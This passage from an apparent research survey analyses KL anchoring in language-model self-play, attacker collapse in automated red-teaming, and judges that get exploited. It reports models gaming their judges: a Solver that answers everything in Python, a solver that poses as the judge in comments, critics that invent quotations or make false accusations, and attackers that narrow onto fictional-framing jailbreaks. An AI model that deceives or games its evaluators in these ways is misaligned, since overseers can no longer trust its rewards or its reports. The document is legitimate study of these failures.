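R-Diverse penalizes the Challenger if a new question is too similar to any single earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. To measure similarity, it translates each question into a short program that represents the solution method, so problems with different stories but the same mathematics count as similar. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training data.

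With these changes, the duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller model's mathematics score rose every round to reach 52.6. Removing both the memory penalty and the old training questions lowered the final score to 49.6. Removing only the old questions lowered it to 51.2, so slightly more than half of the benefit seems to come from the penalty.

Li and colleagues also published a cross-play matrix for R-Diverse. It shows the percentage of questions from each Challenger that each Solver answered correctly.

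| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Challenger 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Challenger 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Challenger 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Challenger 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

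Later Solvers did better on almost every set of questions. The five dips amount to at most three questions out of 200. Each Challenger trained against the previous Solver, and the success rates for those pairings alone (47.5%, 50.5%, 49.5%, 48% and 47%) don't show the improvement.

R-Zero has no matching matrix, so we can't tell whether R-Diverse removed a cycle or R-Zero never had one. Practice on old questions could also explain why later Solvers were still able to answer them.

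#### The KL penalty in these runs

R-Diverse used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for both players. Li and colleagues don't state the coefficient for R-Zero or identify the reference model. If each round used its own starting model as the reference, the penalty discouraged large changes within a round but did not penalize cumulative drift from the original model.

The KL penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the training algorithm, GRPO, normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers before adding the penalty. The Solver's reward is 0 or 1, so that standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and the penalty's τ is about 0.005 or less in units of the original reward.

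The runs without the memory penalty probably kept the same KL coefficient. If so, a KL penalty of this strength could not replace the memory penalty. These runs provide little evidence on whether a stronger KL penalty with a fixed reference could.

### Varying the anchor in preference self-play

Tang and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by taking SPPO, which has no fixed anchor, and adding a penalty on distance from the original model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a small preference model, PairRM, as judge, and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge.

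They first extended SPPO from its usual three rounds to nine, without an anchor.

| Round | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation against PairRM. Responses became longer in every round, which supports this explanation because it looks more like a steady drift towards something PairRM rewards than like cycling. The policy could still have cycled in some other respect, such as tone or formatting.

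After three rounds, anchoring the model with a penalty on KL(π, μ) raised the length-corrected win rate to 34.2%, compared with 28.5% for the published SPPO model. Adding a penalty on the KL in the other direction, KL(μ, π), raised it to 35.4%. A penalty on chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, reached only 30.0%. The benefit also depended on the base model, at 4.9 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 1.3 for Gemma-2-2B.

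Stronger anchoring sometimes lowered scores. When responses were scored by a different reward model, raising the coefficient on KL(π, μ) from 0.5 to 1 lowered Mistral's score from 0.718 to 0.715, while SPPO scored 0.716. Penalising only KL(μ, π) shortened responses, but the raw win rate fell as the penalty grew. Tang and colleagues note that this penalty does not meet a condition of their convergence theorem, though the lower win rate doesn't show that training failed to converge.

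Their loss multiplies win rates by the step size η, so τ is roughly equivalent to their coefficient divided by η. With a step size of 500, as in the COMAL experiments, a coefficient of 0.5 would correspond to a τ of about 0.001. This is a weak anchor compared with the rock-paper-scissors example, even though it had a large effect on the benchmark.

#### Less cycling or less over-optimisation

Tang and colleagues' measures cannot show whether a benchmark score fell because the policy moved to a bad part of a loop or because it learned to exploit the judge. An anchor could help with either problem. Tang and colleagues illustrate the value of anchoring with a small mathematical game in which the unanchored learner converges smoothly, without cycling, to the equilibrium of an inaccurate judge.

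The diversity results are equally ambiguous. Over three rounds, the overlap between different responses to the same prompt fell from 0.747 to 0.691 with the KL(π, μ) penalty, but rose slightly without an anchor, from 0.751 to 0.758. Responses should be more varied if the policy settles on a mixture of strategies instead of rotating between extremes, but they will also be more varied if it stays close to a varied reference model, even in a game without loops.

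One result complicates the over-optimisation explanation. After three rounds, the model with both KL penalties beat the SPPO model in 57% of comparisons judged by PairRM, the judge both had trained against. If SPPO's only problem were over-optimising for PairRM, it should have won most of those comparisons. The anchor may have reduced cycling or simply made optimisation more effective, and we can't tell which from one matchup between the final models.

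### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these projects both varied τ and tested saved versions against one another at each setting, so each provides only part of the necessary evidence. Wallace and colleagues published a cross-play matrix but reported no anchor. Li and colleagues published a matrix for a single penalty strength, and Tang and colleagues varied the penalty but did not publish a matrix.

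Preference self-play would be convenient for doing both. A developer could train the same pretrained model with τ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, in win-rate units, and repeat each run with three random seeds. Saving 20 versions of the model per run gives 190 pairs. Comparing each pair on 1,000 prompts would take about 2.3 million judgements across the 12 runs, which is feasible with a judge as small as PairRM. The tests would need only 20,000 responses per run, compared with about 100,000 for one round of SPPO training.

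Two judges should score every matrix, the one used in training and an independent one.

| Later versions against earlier ones, by the training judge | By the independent judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win consistently | Win consistently | Real progress |
| Win consistently | Lose | Over-optimisation |
| Win against some and lose to others, in repeated loops | Any result | Strategy cycling |

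If a fixed anchor damps cycling, the third pattern should become rarer as τ increases. But an anchored policy also moves less, and policies that stay close together have smaller loops. The developer should therefore compare versions at similar KL divergences from μ. The developer should also do a set of runs that penalise only distance from the previous version, with the penalty set so that each update is about as large as in the anchored runs. If those runs still cycle while the anchored ones settle, the fixed reference rather than the smaller steps is responsible.

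Testing whether a shared starting model helps prevent cycling requires two separately trained players and no KL penalty. In some runs, both players would start from the same pretrained model, and in others, they would start from different developers' models. More cycling in the second group would support the claim that a shared start helps, while frequent cycling in both groups would count against it.

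The experiment also needs a case where cycling should occur. The developer could use an artificial judge that prefers short answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to lists, and lists to short answers. If the unanchored model doesn't cycle among the three, the run is too short or its updates are too small, and finding no cycling under the ordinary judge would be very weak evidence against cycling.

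## Attacker collapse under a KL penalty

In several projects, attackers collapsed despite a KL penalty, often while their success rates kept rising. The problem is as old as the idea of training one language model to attack another. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Perez and colleagues introduced that idea in 2022, using a toxicity classifier for the reward and a defender that never changed. Later projects trained the defender too. Liu and colleagues argue that a changing defender keeps the attacks varied, but the evidence for this is mixed.

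### How a success-only reward narrows the attacks

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks on the same topic and a judge marks each one a success or a failure. GRPO, which most of the runs below use, scores each attack by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Training then makes attacks with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

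| Successes out of 16 | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

Early in training, few attacks work, so a lone success gets a large positive score and the next batch contains more attacks like it. Later, the attacker's most common approach works nearly every time, and the few failures get large negative scores. Some of those failures will be attempts at a different approach, so training discourages variety. If all 16 attacks succeed, every score is zero, even if the attacks are identical.

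Even when two kinds of attack work equally well, the attacker can come to use one more than the other. If the first batch happens to contain more successes of one kind, the next batch will contain more attempts of that kind, and nothing in the reward corrects the imbalance.

### What the KL penalty allows

Against a fixed defender, the best policy for an attacker with a penalty of strength τ on KL(π, μ) takes the same form as the anchored equilibrium, with each attack's success rate as its payoff. Attacks that succeed equally often keep the proportions they had under μ, so the penalty opposes random drift. But it has much less effect on attacks that succeed at different rates. Suppose μ produces ten kinds of attack equally often, nine have the same success rate, and the tenth succeeds somewhat more often. The table shows the tenth kind's share of all attacks under the best policy.

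| Penalty strength τ | Tenth kind succeeds 10 points more often | Tenth kind succeeds 30 points more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The penalty for concentrating on one kind of attack is small. Writing only the tenth kind puts the attacker ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from μ. At τ = 0.005, the penalty for this is equivalent to about 0.012 of success rate, while a ten-point advantage raises the average success rate by 0.09. The penalty also grows slowly with rarity. For always using a kind of attack that μ writes once in 10,000 tries, it would be 0.046. The attacker is unlikely to discover much that is rarer, so at this strength the penalty rules out very little that the attacker can find by sampling.

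The penalty's effect on abandoned attacks depends on the direction of the divergence. KL(π, μ) weights each term by π, so an attack that the attacker has abandoned adds nothing to the sum, however often μ would write it. The penalty is heavy only for text that μ would rarely write. KL(μ, π) weights each term by μ, so it grows without limit as the attacker abandons anything that μ writes. With τ = 0.005 and a ten-point advantage for one of the ten kinds of attack, a penalty on KL(μ, π) would leave each of the other nine with about 0.5% of attacks, compared with about one in 500 million under KL(π, μ), though the kind with the advantage would still make up more than 95%.

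GRPO's usual penalty estimates KL(π, μ), but when training differentiates that estimate directly on freshly sampled text, the average gradient is that of KL(μ, π), token by token. In principle, this protects abandoned attacks, but nearly all of the protection comes from the rare samples in which the attacker writes one, and a collapsed attacker may not do so during an entire run.

KL(π, μ) also slightly rewards randomness because it falls as the attacker's output becomes less predictable. The attacker can get this reward by varying its wording. If it always uses the tenth kind of attack but varies the phrasing as μ would, the divergence is only 2.3 nats, or less than 0.01 nats per token over a 300-token attack.

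### Self-RedTeam with a fixed and a moving defender

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. In each role, it writes private reasoning that its opponent doesn't see. A token-level KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 keeps the model near its initial version. For comparison, they also trained a model only as an attacker, against a fixed defender.

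The attacker-only model collapsed into a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seed prompts were about something else. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse, measured by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics.

| | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 30% or less |
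| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Perplexity under the base model | 8.62 | 24.74 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. These figures mean that the collapsed attacks were more probable under the base model than the varied ones, by about one nat per token. The attacker therefore collapsed onto text that was fairly ordinary for the reference model, where a KL(π, μ) penalty is weakest. The penalty might even be larger for the varied attacker, although that attacker's greater randomness would offset some of the difference.

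The changing defender may not be the only cause of the variety in attacks. In self-play the same parameters serve both roles, so learning to defend also changes the attacker. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, self-play produced less diverse attacks than any other version, including the one with a fixed defender.

#### The theorem and the game they trained

Collapse also makes Liu and colleagues' safety theorem less meaningful in practice. The proof is by contradiction. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and get the best possible score. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium. This argument holds only if the attacker will switch to any prompt that works. A collapsed attacker has stopped trying most prompts, so a defender can win nearly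 every round of training and still be unsafe on prompts it never sees.

The trained game also differs from the one in the theorem. Both players earn extra reward for formatting their reasoning correctly, and the attacker also earns reward for keeping its seed's intent. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as soft constraints on which policies are allowed, and say that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game. However, the constraints seem to exclude both policies that the proof relies on. The attacker has to remain able to write harmless prompts, so it can't send the same harmful prompt every time, and the defender may not refuse harmless requests, so it can't refuse everything. The proof could probably be repaired with a defender that refuses only harmful prompts, but that assumes a defender can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

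Their account of the extra rewards doesn't cover the KL penalty either, so training can at most reach an anchored equilibrium, which can leave weaknesses in place.

### AdvGRPO and the entropy remedies

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, uses much larger KL weights of 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender. The attacker first trains alone and then alternates with the defender, ten steps at a time. GPT-4.1 scores how fully the defender's answer meets the harmful request and how well the attacker's prompt stays on topic, follows its assigned strategy and reads coherently. The algorithm normalises each score separately before combining them, so that the most variable score doesn't dominate.

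When a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained with a 7-billion-parameter defender, their rewards fluctuated before converging at around 500 steps. Runs lasted at most 500 steps, so there was little time to see whether the rewards stayed stable. Rewards can also converge because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. The researchers kept the version of the defender from when the attack reward levelled off, because they thought further training would only fit it to the attacker's narrow range of attacks.

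That range was mostly fictional framing, in which the attacker presents a harmful request as material for a story. The researchers tried two remedies to keep the model's choice of tokens random. One was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where the strategy usually becomes clear. The other, OPEFO, rescales the training signal on individual tokens so that overall entropy stays level. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1, then had each write eight attacks per request.

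| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end, in nats | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Distance between embeddings (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered success by ten points and mostly changed the setting of the story, for instance from a novel to a documentary or a training course. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. OPEFO had almost nothing to correct, because entropy was already nearly level. An attacker can evidently keep its token choices fairly random while using one strategy, so neither token entropy nor a token-level KL penalty measures variety of strategy. The table compares the remedies but omits the untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much variety the training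 had removed.

The collapse may have left the defender vulnerable to some attacks. After training against the larger attacker, the defender gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set, down from 18.8%. On a collection of jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt an unrestricted persona, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of training attacks explains the weaker result, but they didn't test this by training a defender against more varied attacks.

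### Three runs with success as the only reward

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tried to reproduce this collapse with a simpler reward. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The reward depended only on whether a classifier judged the attack successful, and the KL weight was 0.005. The attacker was updated 24 times, and the defender was updated after every second attacker update.

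To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and averaged the distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. Dividing by the untrained attacker's average gives the share of diversity that remains.

| Run | Diversity remaining | Among attacks of similar length | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
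| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, so length explains part of the decline. The length-adjusted figures are less certain. Their intervals extend above 0.75 in every run but stay below 1.

The decline was also slow to appear. In the first run, diversity rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. A developer who checked only the early updates would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

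Across the three runs, the share of successful attacks that used hypothetical framing rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The final share varied by run (79%, 63% and 32%), but all three runs lost about the same amount of diversity. The third run kept a fairly even mix of strategies, so much of its loss must have come from attacks becoming more alike within each strategy.

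Tava decided to end training after seeing interim results, which makes the intervals somewhat optimistic. All three runs used the same test requests. The study also lacked a comparison run without a learning defender, so it could not identify the cause of the collapse.

### Freezing the defender and halving the learning rate

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* adds that comparison. Tava trained one attacker against a learning defender, one against a frozen defender, and one against a learning defender at half the attacker learning rate. Success in the table is the share of attacks that beat the untrained defender.

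| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity remaining at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity remaining at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The learning defender delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and even the delay may be smaller than it looks. Tava's three earlier runs also had a learning defender, but their diversity at iteration 12 was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, well below 0.891. Chance differences between runs were also large early on. The first two arms had identical settings until the first defender update, but their diversity differed by 0.16 after two iterations.

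This seems to conflict with Self-RedTeam, where self-play attacks stayed varied throughout training. One possible reason is that Tava's defender was trained too little to stop the attacker's main approach from working. Each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps, and late in the run 57 to 65% of training attacks still beat the current defender.

Halving the learning rate preserved diversity mainly because the attacker learned less. When Tava compared the arms at points where 50 to 60% of attacks succeeded, diversity averaged 0.87 with a learning defender, 0.71 with the halved learning rate and 0.64 with the frozen defender. Each average comes from at most four saved versions.

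#### Where the narrowing starts

Tava's records fit the feedback loop described above, with some gaps. In all 72 attacker updates from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of valid attacks. In iterations 2 to 12 of the new runs, an attack that most resembled a successful one from the previous iteration was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. That advantage was about the same after a defender update as between updates, so the defender was not learning to block the attacks that had just worked.

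The GRPO scores also changed in the expected order. Against the learning defender, attacks with the most common opening scored above zero on average over iterations 9 to 14. From iteration 17 they averaged near zero, and attacks with other openings had clearly negative scores.

However, Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, a strategy's overrepresentation among successful attacks barely predicted its growth in the next batch, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The loop may act on finer details than these broad strategy labels capture, or something else may contribute to the collapse.

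The KL penalty was active throughout but weak. Apart from a few brief spikes, the attacker's mean KL divergence from its base model stayed below 3. At a weight of 0.005, a divergence of 3 adds 0.015 to the loss, while a successful attack in a group where a quarter of attacks succeed has a score of 1.73. At half the learning rate, the divergence never exceeded 1.2 in the first 19 iterations, and diversity had fallen below 0.75 by then, so the attacker could collapse without moving far from its base model.

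These results come from one run per arm, one judge and one embedding model. The dominant attacks' advantage could reflect the judge's preferences as much as a weakness in the defender. All three arms used the same KL weight, so comparing them can't isolate the penalty's effect.

### How collapse interacts with cycling

Collapse can hide a cycle. In the two-attack loop described earlier, attack A beats only defence 1 and attack B beats only defence 2. If the attacker has collapsed onto A, the defender switches to defence 2 and stays there. Attack success falls to zero, and training appears to have converged. A cross-play matrix would show no loop, because none of the saved attackers uses B. To discover that defence 2 is vulnerable to B, the developer would have to test the final defender against attacks from another source, such as the untrained attacker or a separate run.

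Collapse can also delay a cycle until after the run has ended. When all 16 attacks in a group fail, GRPO gives each a score of zero. Tava's training code then drops the group, so the KL penalty on those attacks doesn't pull the attacker back towards the reference either. The attacker can recover only by happening to write B. At 1,536 attacks per iteration, an attack whose share had fallen to one in 100,000 would appear about once every 65 iterations, and Tava's runs lasted 24 iterations.

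If B does appear, collapse can help sustain the cycle. The defender has been training only against A and may have forgotten how to stop B. B then succeeds, gets the highest possible score as the only success in its group, and starts to replace A. The defender learns to stop B and may then forget how to stop A. An anchor that kept B at a few percent of attacks would interrupt this pattern, because the defender would keep training against B. This benefit is separate from damping rotations, and it requires an anchor strong enough to prevent collapse.

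None of these projects shows which of these effects occurs in practice. Tava tested attackers against the untrained defender and the current one, but not against the defenders in between. AdvGRPO's fluctuating rewards are not enough to tell the effects apart. Neither is a changing mix of attacks, since Tava's attacker alternated between two dominant strategies even when the defender was frozen.

### Whether a stronger anchor would prevent collapse

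These penalties were weak. With GRPO's reward scaling, as in R-Diverse, Tava's KL weight of 0.005 corresponds to a τ of at most 0.0025 in units of success rate, which is lower than every value in the table of ten attacks. Collapse at that strength is almost no evidence about whether an anchor a hundred times stronger would prevent it.

AdvGRPO's KL weight of 0.1, which corresponds very roughly to a τ of 0.05, is a somewhat better test. At that τ, a ten-point advantage raises one kind of attack from 10% to 45% of the total, and a 30-point advantage raises it to 98%. Training against GPT-4.1 raised the larger attacker's single-turn success on one benchmark from 23% to 79%, so the differences between good and bad attacks were probably large enough to overwhelm this penalty too.

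A strong enough KL penalty would prevent collapse, but it can also prevent the attacker from improving. Suppose nine of ten kinds of attack succeed 20% of the time and the tenth succeeds 80% of the time. An untrained attacker that uses all ten equally often succeeds 26% of the time. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, the tenth kind makes up 98% of attacks after training, and overall success is 79%. At τ = 1, the tenth kind makes up 17% of attacks, so the attacks stay varied, but overall success is 30% and most of the possible improvement is lost.

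Anchoring is more likely to help when many different attacks work about equally well, because the attacker can then keep them all without losing success. Tava's data suggest that it could help somewhat. Over the first three updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks had about 73 to 87% of the spread of all attacks. An attacker that wrote only those successes, in their original proportions, would lose the remaining 13 to 27% under any anchor. The actual runs lost 37 to 39%, so a stronger anchor might have preserved part of the difference. The comparison is rough because few attacks succeeded that early and the two figures come from different sets of requests.

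An alternative is to reward the attacker for attacks that differ from its others. Both *Learning to Attack and Defend* and Tava's second study propose this, but neither tried it. Such a reward can favour a new strategy even when it succeeds less often, whereas a KL penalty only favours what the reference model already tends to write.

Each project compared the diversity of attackers trained with the same KL weight. The weights differ between projects, but so does almost everything else. For example, Tava's learning rate for the attacker was 100 times the one AdvGRPO used in co-training. A direct test could repeat Tava's setup with KL weights of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 and several random seeds for each. It would have to compare the attackers at equal success rates, because a heavily penalised attacker could stay diverse just by learning slowly, as the attacker with half the learning rate did for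 its first 12 iterations.

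## Gamed judges and narrow exploits that survive anchoring

A player in training can exploit a weakness in its opponent, or exploit a weakness in the judge to earn reward for output nobody wanted. A KL anchor discourages both only by penalizing divergence from the reference model, and at the strengths developers have used, the penalty for most exploits is small.

### The price of an exploit

Suppose the reference policy μ produces some kind of output with total probability p. If a player puts all its probability on that kind of output and keeps the variants in the same proportions as μ, its KL penalty is τ ln(1/p), the same quantity that set the bound on replies to an anchored equilibrium. The table gives this penalty in units of reward.

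| How often μ writes the exploit | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Once in a million | 0.07 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Once in a trillion | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 |

If reward runs from 0 to 1, no player will move entirely onto an exploit whose KL penalty exceeds 1. But at τ = 0.005, a reward gain of 1 offsets the penalty for 200 nats of divergence, which is enough for output that μ would produce about once in 10⁸⁷ samples.

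The anchored player switches to an exploit fairly abruptly as its gain passes the KL penalty for using it. For example, if μ writes an exploit once in a million tries and τ = 0.005, the best anchored policy uses it 2% of the time when it earns 0.05 more than other outputs. That share rises to 55% at a gain of 0.07 and 99.8% at 0.1.

In practice, the difficulty of finding an exploit is more often the limit than the KL penalty, because training can only reinforce what the player happens to write. But a player can reach a very rare output in steps. Suppose an exploit needs six changes that each appear once in 100 tries. The complete exploit appears only once in a trillion tries, but training can add the changes one at a time if each raises the reward by more than the 0.023 it adds to the KL penalty at τ = 0.005.

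#### What normalisation does to the price

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so its KL weight, β, is not the τ in the table. Suppose a judge gives 12 of 16 answers a score of 0.70 and the other four, which flatter it, 0.71. After normalisation, the flattering answers score +1.73 and the others −0.58, as if the judge had given the four 1 and the rest 0. With β = 0.005, the gain of 0.01 can offset about 460 nats of KL divergence. Other differences between the answers would normally dilute this effect, but a small, consistent bias in the judge can still become a strong training signal.

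*Learning to Attack and Defend* normalises each of its scores separately, which can amplify a small bias in any one of them.

Averaging KL over tokens is easy to misread. In that paper's loss, the reward and KL terms are both sums over tokens divided by the same total, so averaging doesn't change their relative weight. A training log might show 0.01 nats per token, which looks negligible but adds up to 3 nats over a 300-token answer. If another implementation subtracted the average KL per token from the reward for the whole answer, the penalty on an exploit in that answer would be 300 times smaller. At a KL weight of 0.005, one unit of reward would then offset 60,000 nats.

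The way GRPO estimates the penalty weakens it further. When training differentiates the usual estimate directly, the pull against a sampled token is

β × (1 − μ/π)

where μ and π are the probabilities that the two models give that token. This can never exceed β, however rare the token is under μ. A penalty whose gradient followed KL(π, μ) would pull with a strength of β × ln(π/μ). For a token that the policy writes 90% of the time and μ writes once in a million tries, that is almost 14 times as strong. The price table is therefore optimistic about how well GRPO's anchor holds back a rare exploit.

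### Language Self-Play

In a run at Meta, players exploited a judge despite the anchor. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one model playing both a Challenger, which wrote instructions, and a Solver, which answered them. A reward model scored the answers. The Solver was trained to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it, while a KL penalty discouraged both from moving away from the initial model.

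Kuba and colleagues call the KL penalty pivotal because it keeps the Challenger from writing meaningless strings that happen to defeat the Solver. In some experiments, though, play still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code wasn't useful.

A KL anchor is bad at preventing this sort of exploit. An instruction-tuned model already writes Python fluently, so the only rare step is choosing to answer in code when none was requested. If μ made that choice once in 10,000 tries, always making it would add 9.2 nats of KL, a penalty of 0.046 in reward at τ = 0.005. Kuba and colleagues don't report their KL weight, so the actual penalty is unknown.

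Their remedy was to add a reward for quality. The frozen reference model gives each exchange up to seven points for criteria such as a clear instruction and a useful answer, and both players receive the points. The Challenger therefore gains from writing instructions that the Solver can answer well. They report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely. However, the game is no longer zero-sum, and because the Challenger's bonus depends partly on the Solver's answer, the convergence theorems for anchored games no longer apply.

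The benchmark results are less decisive than the description. One starting model had already had ordinary reinforcement learning and beat the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 40.9% of AlpacaEval prompts. After further training from that model, the purely adversarial version scored 40.0% and the version with the quality reward scored 43.1%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. When training started from the original model, the two versions were nearly equal, at 40.1% and 40.6%.

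Those comparisons also used a different reward model from the one that rewarded Python. With the earlier reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that higher reward did not improve AlpacaEval scores under any method they tried. Replacing that flawed reward model may have helped as much as adding the quality reward.

### Settling on an exploit

This can happen without cycling. Suppose a solver answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a judge decides whether the solver wins. Bluffing sways the judge somewhat, and confident accusations sway it much more. The table gives the solver's win rate.

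| | Critic points out real errors | Critic makes confident false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Solver explains its work honestly | 80% | 45% |
| Solver bluffs | 85% | 55% |

Bluffing helps the solver against either critic, and false accusations help the critic against either solver. Each player has one best strategy whatever the other does, so training moves steadily to the bottom right corner and stays there. A cross-play matrix would show no loops, and the final win rate of 55% would look like a healthy, balanced contest, even though both players are deceiving the judge.

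An anchor suppresses both exploits only if it is strong. Suppose μ bluffs 1% of the time as solver and makes false accusations 1% of the time as critic. At τ = 0.005, both players use their exploits more than 99.9% of the time at the anchored equilibrium. At τ = 0.05, the solver bluffs 6% of the time, but the critic still makes false accusations 91% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the solver bluffs 1% of the time and the critic makes false accusations 2% of the time. However, an anchor this strong would also keep an honest technique just as rare if it was equally rare under μ and raised the win rate by the same amount.

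*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this outcome in debate a "persuasion saddle point", where debaters exploit a judge's preference for things like confident jargon. The survey describes it only in general terms and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Debate with a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the most informative measurements so far. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, having it write a solution as "Alice" and a critique as "Bob". A smaller, frozen Gemini model read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers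 only to measure progress.

For comparison, Alice also trained alone against the same judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to write comments posing as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate prevented most of this, though the gain in peak accuracy was modest.

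| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, scored by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, scored by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, scored against the right answers | 77.3% |

The stability after the peak matters more, because a developer without the right answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The comparison pools three runs without Bob and four with him, and the top score comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is.

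The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value for stability.

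They looked for cycling by playing saved versions of Alice and Bob against opponents from up to 5% of the run earlier or later. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through the run and Bob until about 25%, after which the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. A slow cycle could have gone unnoticed because the opponents came from such nearby points in the run. Still, the main danger in these experiments was a critic that won steadily by exploiting the judge, not cycling.

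Kenton and colleagues describe their training algorithm only as proprietary, so their runs don't show what a KL anchor would have added. A long critique made of ordinary sentences is not very improbable text, so a word limit restricts it much more directly than a KL penalty does.

Both players became more deceptive when the judge was weakened by removing its private reasoning and shortening its responses. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and when Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations. Yet with her reply included, her accuracy nearly matched the result under the normal judge. When both players exploit a judge, their effects can partly cancel out, so deceptive behavior at equilibrium doesn't always mean the solver is inaccurate.

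According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had less favourable results: the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for the model, which left the critic little to learn about honest criticism.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives two conditions under which a critic helps, based on debates run without training. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Training can undermine the second condition, because a critic gets more reward when the judge accepts its claims without checking them.

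#### Exploits close to the reference

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play against judges that have no reference answer. The same pattern of exploitation appeared without training, when Zhou generated several answers and kept the one the judge ranked highest.

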